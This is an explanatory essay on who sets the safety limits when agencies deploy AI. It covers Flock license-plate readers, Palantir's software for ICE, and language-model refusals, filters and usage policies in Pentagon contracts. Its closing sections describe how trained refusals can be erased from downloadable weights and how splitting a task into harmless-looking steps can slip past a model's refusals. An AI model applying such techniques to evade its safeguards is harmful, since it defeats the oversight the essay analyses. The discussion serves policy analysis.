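# Who sets the safety limits when government agencies configure AI systems themselves

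## How an agency configures an AI system it has bought

Government agencies such as police departments and ministries buy artificial-intelligence systems from private companies. These systems include camera networks that read license plates, face-recognition software, platforms that link separate databases, and large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company that makes a system is its developer. Sometimes a second company, an integrator, builds the developer's model into its own product and sells it to the agency.

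After buying an AI system, an agency still has to choose who may use it, how long it keeps data, which other agencies can see that data and, if it uses a language model, what standing instructions the model receives. These choices make up the system's configuration. Any setting the agency does not change keeps the developer's default value.

The settings an agency chooses determine much of what the system cannot do. A police department that deletes license plate records after seven days, for example, cannot trace a car's movements back over a month, for good reasons or bad ones. An agency employee selects the settings, but the developer decided which options to offer and which to select by default. The contract may also give the developer rights that don't appear on any settings page, and a state legislature may have outlawed one of the options.

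### Five places to set a limit

State laws limit how agencies can use and share plate-reader data. California bars police from sharing it across state lines, Virginia allows plate readers only for a limited set of criminal investigations, and Illinois requires out-of-state agencies to attest in writing that they will not use Illinois data to enforce other states' laws on abortion or immigration. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights cites all three laws in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) and says agencies seem to break them regularly.

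The agency and developer next agree on a contract, often with a usage policy attached, which sets out the developer's rules on what customers may do. Flock Safety, which reportedly has more plate readers in service than any American competitor, refers readers of its *License Plate Reader Policy* to a "Permitted Purpose" in its terms and conditions. A contract can also loosen limits through a lawful-use term, which lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, even one the usage policy prohibits. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* that Google accepted such a term in April 2026 for the Pentagon's use of its Gemini models.

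The product also has built-in limits. An agency can change the defaults but not the fixed features, such as a search form that will not run until the user fills in a reason.

The agency also has its own rules about who gets a login, for which kinds of case, and what happens to an employee who breaks the policy. It is not always clear whether such a rule originated with the agency. The City of Raleigh, in *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, describes automatic deletion after 30 days as a more restrictive practice that its police department adopted, but 30 days was also Flock's default until August 2026.

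Last is the conduct of the person at the keyboard, who may follow the rules or not.

Fixed features are attractive because they prevent an act, whereas statutes, contracts and department policies mostly provide grounds for punishing it afterwards, if anyone notices. But software can act only on the information it receives, so it can block a search when an officer types the word "immigration" but has no access to the officer's motive.

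### One license-plate search

Flock told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). They are in 49 states and more than 5,000 communities, according to Gioino's *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (2026). More than 7,000 organizations are customers, including police, businesses and homeowners' associations, according to The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*. The camera count is Flock's own, but it fits an outside estimate. By August 20, 2026, volunteers at the mapping site DeFlock had located 133,607 plate readers of all makes, about 110,000 of them Flock's, and SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* described that map as probably incomplete.

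When a town decides to install Flock's license plate cameras, Flock decides what goes into each record. The cameras photograph every vehicle that passes, and software records the plate number and issuing state, the vehicle's color and make, the date, the time and the camera's location. The software also notes finer details, including roof racks and aftermarket wheels, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. A detective looking for a stolen car can search by plate number, or by description if the plate is unknown. Flock states in *How Flock Protects and Manages Data* that the plate readers collect no face-recognition data and no information about drivers.

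The retention period, the time before the system deletes a record, determines how far back the detective can look. For nine years Flock's default was 30 days. Garrett Langley, the company's chief executive, cut it to seven in August 2026, but existing customers keep the period they had (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). A customer may choose a longer or shorter period, though state law sometimes sets it instead. The contract can override all of this. Gioino reports that the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found an agreement under which Flock keeps the data for five years.

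The sharing setting determines whose cameras a search covers. Each customer has an administrator who can share the agency's records with nobody, with individually named agencies, with every agency inside a given radius, or with the whole state. Agencies anywhere in the country can also join a pool called National Lookup. According to Flock's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a National Lookup search requires a complete plate number and covers only the cameras of departments that have joined the pool. An agency joins by ticking one checkbox. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that about 75 percent of its law-enforcement customers had done so, a figure published by the ACLU, the civil-liberties organization.

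That checkbox has large effects. A resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained records showing that more than 17 million searches had included the city's cameras, WSB-TV reported. Houston's police ran 961,395 of them. The Dunwoody police explained that outside agencies were searching nationwide for particular plates, and each such search covers the records of every department in the pool. The total therefore reflects how exposed the data is more than how much interest there was in Dunwoody drivers.

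An agency may not have chosen how widely its data is shared. Flock states in *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026) that sharing is off until the customer turns it on, and that the company gives no outsider access without the customer's permission. But in a January 2026 statement (*City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System*), the City of Mountain View, California, said that Flock had switched on a nationwide search setting for the city's first camera in 2024 without the police department's permission or knowledge, and that several federal agencies had used it between August and November of that year. A statewide search function had also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had never approved.

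In Washington state, it is less clear who chose the settings. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found thousands of Border Patrol searches from May to August 2025 in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized them. The researchers could not determine whether those departments had ticked the National Lookup box or Flock had opened access some other way. In Renton, 91 organizations shared their data directly with the police department, yet the department's own searches ran across as many as 6,511 networks. The center suggested that administrators may struggle to understand what their settings do. If so, agencies chose some of these settings only in a formal sense, without understanding what they allowed.

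California agencies can no longer share data with agencies in other states. State law already prohibited this, and during 2025 Flock built the prohibition into its product by disabling National Lookup in California and blocking sharing relationships with out-of-state agencies. In an email to its California customers, Flock Safety (2026) conceded that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities and wrote that even its own staff could no longer enable it.

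The detective must state a reason before running the search. Flock made this field compulsory and supplies a drop-down menu, but leaves each agency to tell its officers how to fill it in. A case number was optional until Flock announced that it would require one from all police customers by the end of 2026. In Illinois, the company first asked outside agencies to attest that they would respect state law. It then found that some were still searching Illinois data for prohibited reasons, and in June 2025 it added a filter that rejects searches containing terms that point to a prohibited purpose. The filter checks the words entered, so it catches users who are open about such a purpose. Border Patrol staff who searched the Washington networks sometimes entered only "investigation" or "targeting". The Record wrote of Flock's latest controls that it was unclear what would stop an officer from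 lying.

The search returns a list of sightings with times and places. Every plate reading has a confidence score, and Flock decides how doubtful a reading must be before the system flags it or withholds an alert. Langley calls the officer the final safeguard, since someone has to compare the plate with the photograph before acting. He gives an error rate of fewer than nine per million alerts, but that counts only the errors people reported. The agency decides how long to keep the results. Gioino notes that the first town's retention limit does not necessarily bind another department that has pulled a copy.

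Finally, the system records the search in the audit log, including who searched, what they searched for, when, and the reason they gave. Flock designed the log and made it compulsory. Administrators get two monthly reports, one on searches by their own staff and one on searches of their cameras by outsiders. Both list the user, the plate, the time span, the reason and the number of networks searched, but not what the search found. The agency decides whether anyone reads them. When the Washington researchers asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its reports, the city answered that it had never run any.

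### Configuring a language model

An agency may use a large language model for anything from summarizing case files to drafting letters, so no single sequence of steps covers every use. The safety limits are in five parts of the system, and different people control those parts.

The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. These refusals are learned tendencies rather than fixed rules, so they sometimes fail and sometimes block legitimate work. They stay in the model wherever it runs. Changing the settings does not remove them, but someone with the model's files and the necessary skill can train them away.

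The agency mostly sets the system's standing instructions, a text called a system prompt that the model receives before every user's message. A benefits office might tell the model to answer only questions about claims and never to predict the outcome of an appeal. An integrator or the developer may have added instructions that the agency never sees. Since December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has required federal agencies to include terms on truthful and ideologically neutral output in new contracts for language models. An agency may have to ask its vendor which limits the system came with. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), points out that agencies may also ask vendors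 about their system prompts and the kinds of output their filters block.

An agency has a harder time getting information or product changes from a developer when an integrator stands between them. According to the memo, the agency's chances then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate (quoted in Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025).

The agency chooses which data to connect to the model, and this choice may have the widest consequences. A model that has access only to the text a clerk pastes in is a writing aid, but it becomes an investigative tool when connected to arrest records, dispatch logs and plate-reader data, even though its training and refusals have not changed. Flock already sells police a platform called Nova that combines data of this kind.

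Safety filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and can block either. Agencies and vendors negotiate who controls them, as two 2026 Pentagon contracts show. OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps full discretion over its filters and will not supply a model without them. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Both companies claim the same red lines against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

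Whether the developer can enforce these limits depends on where the model runs. When it runs on the developer's servers, requests pass through the developer's filters, and the developer can update those filters or cut off access. OpenAI says it insists on cloud-only deployment for this reason, so that it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines. On an agency's own closed network, the developer may see nothing. The model's trained refusals and the contract still apply, but the developer has little means of checking whether the agency follows the contract. Flock likewise runs its own platform, so it could close off California's data and also open Mountain View's.

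### Three answers

Langley says the agency should set the limits. "Local communities, not Flock, decide their sharing rules," he told Gioino, and he says the same of retention and of the offenses for which outsiders may search. This approach has democratic appeal because voters can remove a mayor or a sheriff but not a software company. It depends on whether agencies know what their settings do and whether supervisors read the logs closely enough to catch an officer who lies.

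OpenAI's Pentagon contract reflects another answer, that the developer should control some of the limits itself. The facts in dispute here are whether a developer can see enough of a customer's use to enforce any limits, whether its filters can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and whether it will keep its limits when a large customer threatens to leave.

The third answer is that legislatures and courts should set the limits. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its plate readers, dismissed Flock's August changes as window dressing, partly because police still decide how long to keep the data. One of its lawyers, Michael Soyfer, argues that the fundamental problem is officers' access to people's movements without a warrant, BGR reported. But a warrant requirement depends on legislatures or courts acting, and in April 2026 Congress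 was still far from passing limits on military AI. Police also have to obey the rule, and evidence from California, Illinois and Virginia suggests they often do not unless the software forces them to.

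## The case for letting the agency decide

Langley treats an AI system like any other equipment a government buys. The developer builds the product and keeps it running, while the agency decides whom to search for, whom to share data with and how long to keep it. If the agency decides badly, voters can remove the officials in charge and courts can rule against them. On this view, a developer that adds its own limits on lawful police work is making public policy without being elected.

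Langley made the case most fully in a June 2025 statement that Flock Safety published after news reports about federal access to its network and about a Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had had an abortion. Some police departments cooperate with federal agents and others refuse. Langley wrote of that choice, "it is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision."

### Why the agency should choose

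Langley's statement begins with an argument from accountability. He wrote that a private company like Flock, which then had about 1,500 employees, cannot determine what counts as a crime or which laws police enforce, and that those decisions belong to the people a majority elects. He added that Flock's staff had answered questions from more than a thousand city councils before the councils voted.

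Councils reach different decisions about the same cameras. DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, reported that Sterling Heights, Michigan, is keeping its Flock contract (*Sterling Heights Stays With Flock*, 2026) and that San Diego's council might end its own over privacy and access to data (*San Diego Could Cut Ties With Flock Safety Over ALPR Access*, 2026). In *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, Rankin and Lauer (2026) cite an opponents' tracker that counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had canceled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026. That is a small share of Flock's 5,000 communities. Most residents may be content with the cameras, or may never have heard of the settings.

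Elections are a weak check on AI systems that voters know little about, and voters may know less about larger systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a platform called ImmigrationOS from the data-analysis company Palantir. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE and Palantir would not disclose how many people the system tracks, which agencies supply its data, or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity.

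State laws also differ, so any single rule from a developer would be wrong somewhere. Local police in some states work with federal agents on immigration offenses, while other states forbid it. Flock would override elected governments in the first group if it blocked every immigration search, and would help police in the second group break the law if it allowed them all. Since August 2026, Flock has let each customer choose the types of offense for which outside agencies may search its data, so a town can open its cameras to a homicide investigation and close them to immigration enforcement. The differences between states are a reason not to have a company write one national rule, but they support letting legislatures decide at least as well as they support letting agencies decide.

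Agencies also know their own work. Langley's statement describes how police in Taylor, Michigan, used Flock's readers with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that investigates cross-border crime, to break up an online child sex trafficking ring. Police arrested seven people. A developer's rule against helping ICE would have blocked those searches. The officers in Taylor knew what kind of case they had, whereas Flock sees little more than a plate number and a stated reason. Flock chose this example to support its position, though, and HSI's name can also make a search look more benign than it is. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), an exchange of letters between the human-rights organization and the company, cites court testimony from federal agents that HSI staff had helped arrest foreign students on the ground that their presence harmed American foreign policy.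 A police department that runs a search for HSI relies on what HSI tells it, which may be incomplete.

Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank in Washington, told Rankin and Lauer that a community has a legitimate interest in both how police use information and how well they prevent crime. He thinks police can strike a balance, but that "it's more likely to come from department policy than company changes." One reason to agree is that a written policy can make distinctions that no drop-down menu contains, such as whether an officer may look up a neighbor's car, and a chief can fire someone who ignores the policy.

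Military customers get the same deference. Maven is software that helps the American military sift intelligence and find targets. The BBC asked Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Britain, whether hurried commanders might have their officers simply approve whatever Maven produced. Mosley replied that military customers decide who makes which decision and that this was not Palantir's role, according to MyJoyOnline's report of the interview.

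Another argument for letting the agency decide is that it owns the data. Flock Safety's *Separating Fact From Fiction* says that customers own all of their data and that only they decide who else sees it. Palantir makes a similar point using terms from European data-protection law, in which a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions. Palantir (2025) describes itself as solely a processor of its customers' data, and Palantir (2024) says that the customers are in control. If that is right, a developer that refuses a search is keeping an owner from its own records. The developer would also have to monitor searches to know which ones to refuse, which would let a private company see live investigations. But this ownership is an arrangement between the agency and the company, and it gives the drivers and immigrants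 in the records no ownership of the data.

The last argument is about reliability. An agency that has built its daily work around a product is in trouble if the supplier objects to the work halfway through an operation. The Pentagon made this argument against Anthropic in 2026. Palantir was involved in that dispute because the department mostly used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's software, as Mathews (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that the government would nationalize the industry's technology if the industry both took away white-collar jobs and let the military down.

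Palantir presents itself as a supplier that will not do this. Mosley said the company does not "pick and choose" among government policies as some technology firms do, Prospect reported. Palantir has also urged institutions to own their model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned, since an agency with its own copy could keep using a model after the supplier left. The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* treats that advice as a sales pitch against AI companies that charge by usage, though the advice could still be good.

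This argument is stronger when the supplier is harder to replace, and agencies influence that themselves. In October 2026, ICE cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Palantir's Foundry platform. Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that ICE's published justification gave no price, schedule or reason for the selection. A second supplier or a contractual notice period would remove much of the danger of sudden withdrawal while letting the developer keep its limits.

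### Palantir's work for ICE

Palantir's immigration work is the hardest test of this view, because the company has defended the principle in writing while ICE used its software in one of the country's most disputed government programs. AFSC's *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Quaker organization that campaigns against the company, puts ICE's contracts with Palantir since 2011 at more than $287 million. It also lists a purchasing agreement of up to $1 billion that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, signed in February 2026.

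For years Palantir worked only with HSI and stayed away from Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch of ICE that detains and deports people. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, Palantir told Amnesty International that it had declined contracts with ERO and with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious human-rights violations. In April 2025 it took on ImmigrationOS, a $30 million project that directly serves ERO. ICE wanted software to help select people for arrest, track those who leave the country on their own, and manage each case from identification to removal.

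Amnesty asked Palantir how it reconciled this with its human-rights policy. In its July 2025 reply, Palantir briefly made the case for letting the agency decide. It wrote that federal contractors should not make the government's policy for it, and that Palantir "is not an oversight authority". It described its job as being a responsible contractor that obeys the law, and said it did not believe that walking away from contentious work led to better results.

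The two letters are hard to reconcile. In 2020 the company judged that ERO's conduct was reason enough to refuse it, and in 2025, with the same president back in office, it wrote that scrutinizing the executive branch was not its place. On the most charitable reading, Palantir believes it may choose its customers and projects but should not police how customers use the software afterward. That fits its statement to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values (Palantir, 2026). It also fits Mosley's refusal to work on a British digital-identity scheme, which he wanted voters rather than company directors to decide on. But choosing projects on those grounds is also a policy judgment. Amnesty agreed that Palantir should not set government policy, but answered that it could still keep its own products from being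 used in abuses, by leaving if necessary.

Palantir says in the letter to EFF that ELITE, a targeting app for ICE officers, finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with a final order of removal or serious criminal charges. Palantir says its role is to integrate data that ICE already has the right to use, including records that show whether a court has put a removal on hold. It also says that each government customer has a separate installation, so there is no master database, and that a permanent log records every action.

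EFF answered with evidence of how officers use ELITE. According to sworn testimony in an Oregon court, ICE agents used it to decide where to carry out sweeps, drawing on data from many sources, including Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. A leaked user guide included instructions to disable filters so that the app would display every target in a "Special Operations" dataset. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports that a senior ICE official effectively said at a border-security conference that Palantir's systems had given officers access to a list of 20 million people on their phones.

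Both accounts could be accurate, if Palantir was describing what it built ELITE to do and the testimony describes what officers did with it. Such a gap is to be expected when the agency decides, and it makes a developer's description of its product poor evidence of how the product is used. If operators can turn a filter off, the filter is a default, and ICE's instructions to its officers set the limit.

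In November 2026 Karp agreed with President Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, and said he had been saying so in private, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). A defender of the agency's authority could say this is how it should work: the contractor advises privately and keeps delivering, and the elected president changes course. The drawback is that ICE kept using the software throughout the period that Karp now thinks was excessive.

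Karp doesn't consistently hold the view his company gave Amnesty, that contractors should not set policy. He told Mathews in March 2026 that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that Silicon Valley should impose them itself through a consortium. That would have contractors agree on joint terms for agencies such as ICE. He wanted "wide license" only for the Defense Department, arguing that America's adversaries will build the same weapons.

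### Whether an agency can judge its own conduct

Critics doubt that an agency will police itself, and some evidence supports them. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, whom it accused of looking up friends and relatives in Flock's system and letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. At ICE, the people in charge of access seem to have loosened it themselves. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials in different regions, who said that Palantir's ELITE app comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone and that officers were working before their background checks were complete. One officer from the recent hiring surge said that new hires could open the app before they had full clearance. The government never published the legally required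 privacy assessment for the app. Neither the Department of Homeland Security nor Palantir responded to Loftus's questions.

Flock Safety's reply, *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026), concedes that officers misuse the system but argues that such cases are rare for a product with more than 140,000 active users a month, and that permanent logs often identified the officer responsible. Flock adds that police already have access to more sensitive databases, and that a corrupt officer without the technology would be just as corrupt and harder to catch. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen searches out of private curiosity, which have also been a problem in the FBI's criminal-justice databases. The Savannah case fits Flock's argument, since the department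 said it learned of the misuse through an audit function that Flock offered.

However, "rare" here means rarely reported, and a department that never reads its logs has nothing to report. The larger weakness is that the reply addresses only officers who break the agency's rules, and has little to offer when the agency's own policy is the problem. If ICE approves of sweeps based on Medicaid data, a perfect log of those sweeps records officers doing their jobs. EFF makes a related point, arguing that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and then changes something. Outside checks worked to some extent in the ELITE case, since a court heard the testimony and officers talked to reporters, but only after the app was in use.

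A developer that leaves judgment to the agency may also come to rely on the agency's word. Langley called the reports about the Texas sheriff's search false, relying mostly on the sheriff's own account and partly on Flock's review of search records, where officers type in their own reasons for searching.

Flock's recent changes also count against Wexler's prediction. When case numbers were optional, departments set their own policy, as Wexler would prefer. Flock is now requiring them, along with a tool that detects abnormal searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them. Langley described these as optional guardrails becoming mandatory. If most departments had adopted them voluntarily, Flock would have had little reason to compel the rest.

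### Drivers from the next town

Local voters can hold a town accountable for its sharing setting, but the setting also covers photographed cars whose owners live elsewhere and cannot vote there. Suppose one town refuses all outside searches and its neighbor joins National Lookup. Police across the country can then search for a resident of the first town who commutes through the second, and the council that the commuter helped elect has no say. Drivers therefore get only the privacy protection of the most permissive town on their route. DeFlock The USA's *Who Really Controls Flock Cameras?* (2026) objects that cities believe they control the cameras, although the data often passes through a private network that few residents can see.

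Defenders of local control can reply that all local policing applies to visitors who had no vote in it, such as drivers who must obey the speed limits and police of every town they pass through. Langley also argues that sharing data is a main purpose of the system, because kidnappers and burglars cross boundaries, and police have used shared data to find abducted children and missing older people. A town uneasy about sharing can limit it.

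Those controls help, but only if the neighboring town uses them. The comparison with a traffic stop is also imperfect, because a stop ends at the roadside, while a plate record can go to thousands of agencies, including some in states where police may use it in ways the driver's own state prohibits. A local official still makes the decision, but many of the people it affects live elsewhere. An agreement between towns could cover some of them, and a state law would cover more.

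The Medicaid data raises a different problem. The same national electorate chooses the government that runs both the health program and ICE, but patients gave their details to get medical care, not for use in deportations. Palantir says that agreements between departments and the Privacy Act of 1974 govern such transfers. EFF replies that the company has not identified the legal basis for this one.

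### The developer's menu

An agency can choose only from the options the developer has built. Before the 2026 changes, Flock's sharing controls mostly sorted outsiders by identity and location, though Illinois also had a filter for prohibited searches. A town elsewhere that wanted to help a neighboring department with homicides but not immigration cases had to rely on that department's promise. Flock also chose the 30-day retention default, which Langley defended in 2025 as shorter than usual, and then cut it to seven days without needing a vote from any council.

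ICE was paying Palantir to do part of the configuring. Its procurement notice for ImmigrationOS, which Amnesty quotes, lists "configuration services" and "engineering services" as well as software licenses. An internal Palantir document published by 404 Media sums up the company's role as "We provide the tools", but it also describes a three-week sprint in which Palantir built prototypes at an HSI laboratory, after which the company expanded the scope of its contract.

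The reply is that a customer who orders a custom system stays in charge. ICE wrote down what it needed, and Palantir built it. A customer who dislikes the options can ask for others or go to a competitor. This argument is persuasive for ICE, which can pay for a prototype and specify its functions, but much less so for a police department with a dozen cameras, which buys the same product as everyone else. Flock switched on the nationwide setting for Mountain View's police, who did not get to choose it.

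Palantir's own letter to EFF weakens the claim that it only supplies a tool. In the letter, the company takes credit for building data-protection controls before European law required them, and for working the laws of war into its defense software when no customer had asked. It also quotes the statement in its code of conduct that technology "is not ethically neutral". A developer that can add such protections unasked can also leave them out, and an agency choosing among the remaining settings might never know.

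## The case for limits that the developer keeps

Supporters of limits that the developer keeps argue that if the developer's menu of settings already decides much of what an agency can do, the developer might as well take responsibility for it. They want the developer to choose a few limits openly and give the agency no way to switch them off.

The case for letting developers keep some limits rests partly on knowledge. A developer has usually tested its system more than any buyer will, and it hears about failures from all its customers. Flock withholds low-confidence plate readings from every police department, and few departments could work out the right threshold themselves. Anthropic argued similarly when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It wrote that today's most capable models are not reliable enough for that use and would endanger troops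 and civilians, according to *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026).

This argument applies only to failures. A mass surveillance system could work perfectly, and Anthropic objects that this use violates fundamental rights. Engineers have no special authority on rights, so a ban on mass surveillance needs a different justification.

One argument for letting developers keep limits is that a developer sells to many agencies at once. It can see the same abuse in several places before any one customer recognizes a pattern, and a single change to the product reaches all of them. Only about a third of Flock's police customers had turned on its optional tool for spotting abnormal searches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. A limit that applies everywhere would also protect commuters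 who drive through towns where they cannot vote.

A developer can also build in limits that bind the person who would otherwise control them. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock system, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced criminal charges over misuse. A safeguard that the chief can switch off can't reliably prevent misuse by the chief. Flock's planned lockout only partly solves this, because the chief may be the administrator who lifts it.

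### What four developers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on how customers may use their AI, and the rules differ most on police work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, is the strictest. It forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. It also forbids tracking people or their property without their consent, including with records collected earlier, and gives face recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. Police may still use Claude for legal research. Read literally, the policy would bar a detective from using Claude to trace a burglar's car through plate-reader records, even with a warrant, unless the department had negotiated an exception.

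OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without the company's review and approval. They ban some uses outright, such as building face-recognition databases without consent, identifying people in public by their biometrics in real time, and predicting crimes from profiling alone. They also require human review before software automates high-stakes actions in areas such as migration, policing and essential government services.

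Microsoft's restrictions are narrower. In May 2024 it changed the rules for its Azure OpenAI service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, to bar American police departments from using the service for face recognition and police everywhere from using it with body cameras or dashcams to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Its code of conduct for AI services forbids persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024 version) also forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but has no detailed section on police work.

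All four companies leave room for exceptions. Anthropic can sign contracts that fit its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In late 2025, its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as the example. Anthropic said it considered, among other things, how much independent and democratic oversight an agency had and how willing the agency was to keep talking to the company. Even an agency with an exception could not use Claude for weapons design or use, censorship, or domestic surveillance. The exceptions applied only to models in a lower risk tier, which at the time excluded Anthropic's most capable ones.

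OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each for one partner, one use and one set of conditions, so its ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use" is not absolute. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* states that the company does not rule out targeting work as a category, though it gives closer scrutiny to systems that automate much of the targeting process. A person need not approve every action of such a system, provided people have made informed decisions about the kinds of target, the area and the length of time it may operate. OpenAI requires human judgment and accountability in how its systems are used, whereas Anthropic's help page kept entire subjects off limits.

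Google reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, a standard that could cover almost any police or military use. Microsoft lets approved customers apply to change its content filters and its monitoring for abuse.

OpenAI compares its exceptions to the common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. Courts publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents with "the company", meaning its own staff, and to announce only the resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether two agencies that made the same request got the same answer.

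The policies have also moved in different directions. The biggest loosening came from Google in February 2025. Since 2018 its AI Principles had listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. The old list restricted which projects Google itself would take on, so deleting it changed no rule for customers, but it did remove an obvious obstacle to the deal Google signed with the Pentagon 14 months later.

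Anthropic's changes were smaller. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) rewrote the passage on law enforcement because the many exceptions had confused readers, and the company stressed that it allowed and prohibited the same things as before. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, prompted partly by weapons and surveillance misuse the company had seen during the year. OpenAI tightened at least one rule. The approval requirement in its *Usage policies* of October 2025 listed national security and intelligence but not law enforcement, which the company added a year later.

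### Four ways to hold a limit

A written rule restrains only customers who intend to obey it. The developer can enforce a limit on other customers in four ways: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, controlling where it runs and who can reach it, and ending the contract. Each depends on how the agency gets the model.

| Means | Classified network | Through an integrator | Downloadable weights |
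|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Still work | Still work | Work until someone removes them |
| Filters | Work if the developer can install and update them there | Work if requests pass through the developer's servers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Hosting and access | Works in a cloud where the developer keeps a role, fails on the agency's own machines | Works, but the developer may see only the integrator | Lost once the files are out |
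| Ending the contract | Stops updates, perhaps not the installed copy | May need the integrator to cut off one agency | Has little effect |

Refusals trained into a model carry over to an agency's own systems better than other limits do. But an agency can ask for a model that refuses less. The Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI in a $200 million contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the version it signed. In its February 2026 statement on classified work, OpenAI wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon models without safety training.

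Refusals also depend on what a request reveals about its purpose. An integrator's software may split the planning of a raid into steps, asking the model to summarize a record, extract an address, and rank a list. Each step looks like office work, so a model that would refuse to plan the raid might do all of them.

When anyone can download a model's weights, refusals give little protection against a determined user. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When the researchers erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The developer's written rules also give little protection. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, although Meta's policy forbade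 military use. Meta called the use unauthorized but had no way to switch the chatbot off.

Filters are easier to update than refusals because the developer can change them without retraining the model. They work well for subjects with a recognizable vocabulary, such as the synthesis of nerve agents. Surveillance is much harder to filter. OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, and a filter that reads one request cannot detect whether a judge authorized it or how many similar requests other officers are making. Logs of all the requests would help, but someone with access has to read them.

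That makes hosting the most important of the four for many government uses. Urwin reports that Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, told critics of its Pentagon contract that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". She argued that a model agencies can reach only through the cloud cannot be built directly into weapons or sensors. OpenAI also says that its security-cleared engineers and researchers are involved in the classified work.

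Anthropic had much less control over Claude in classified use. The Pentagon argued in court that the company was a danger because it had backdoor access to its model inside national security systems. Officials later acknowledged that it had none, and Judge Rita Lin wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). That finding helped Anthropic win, but it also means the company could not have seen a breach of its terms or stopped one from outside. An agency has reason to fear the same access that would let a developer enforce its limits. The Pentagon nonetheless accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so an agency and a developer can sometimes agree on a continuing role for the developer.

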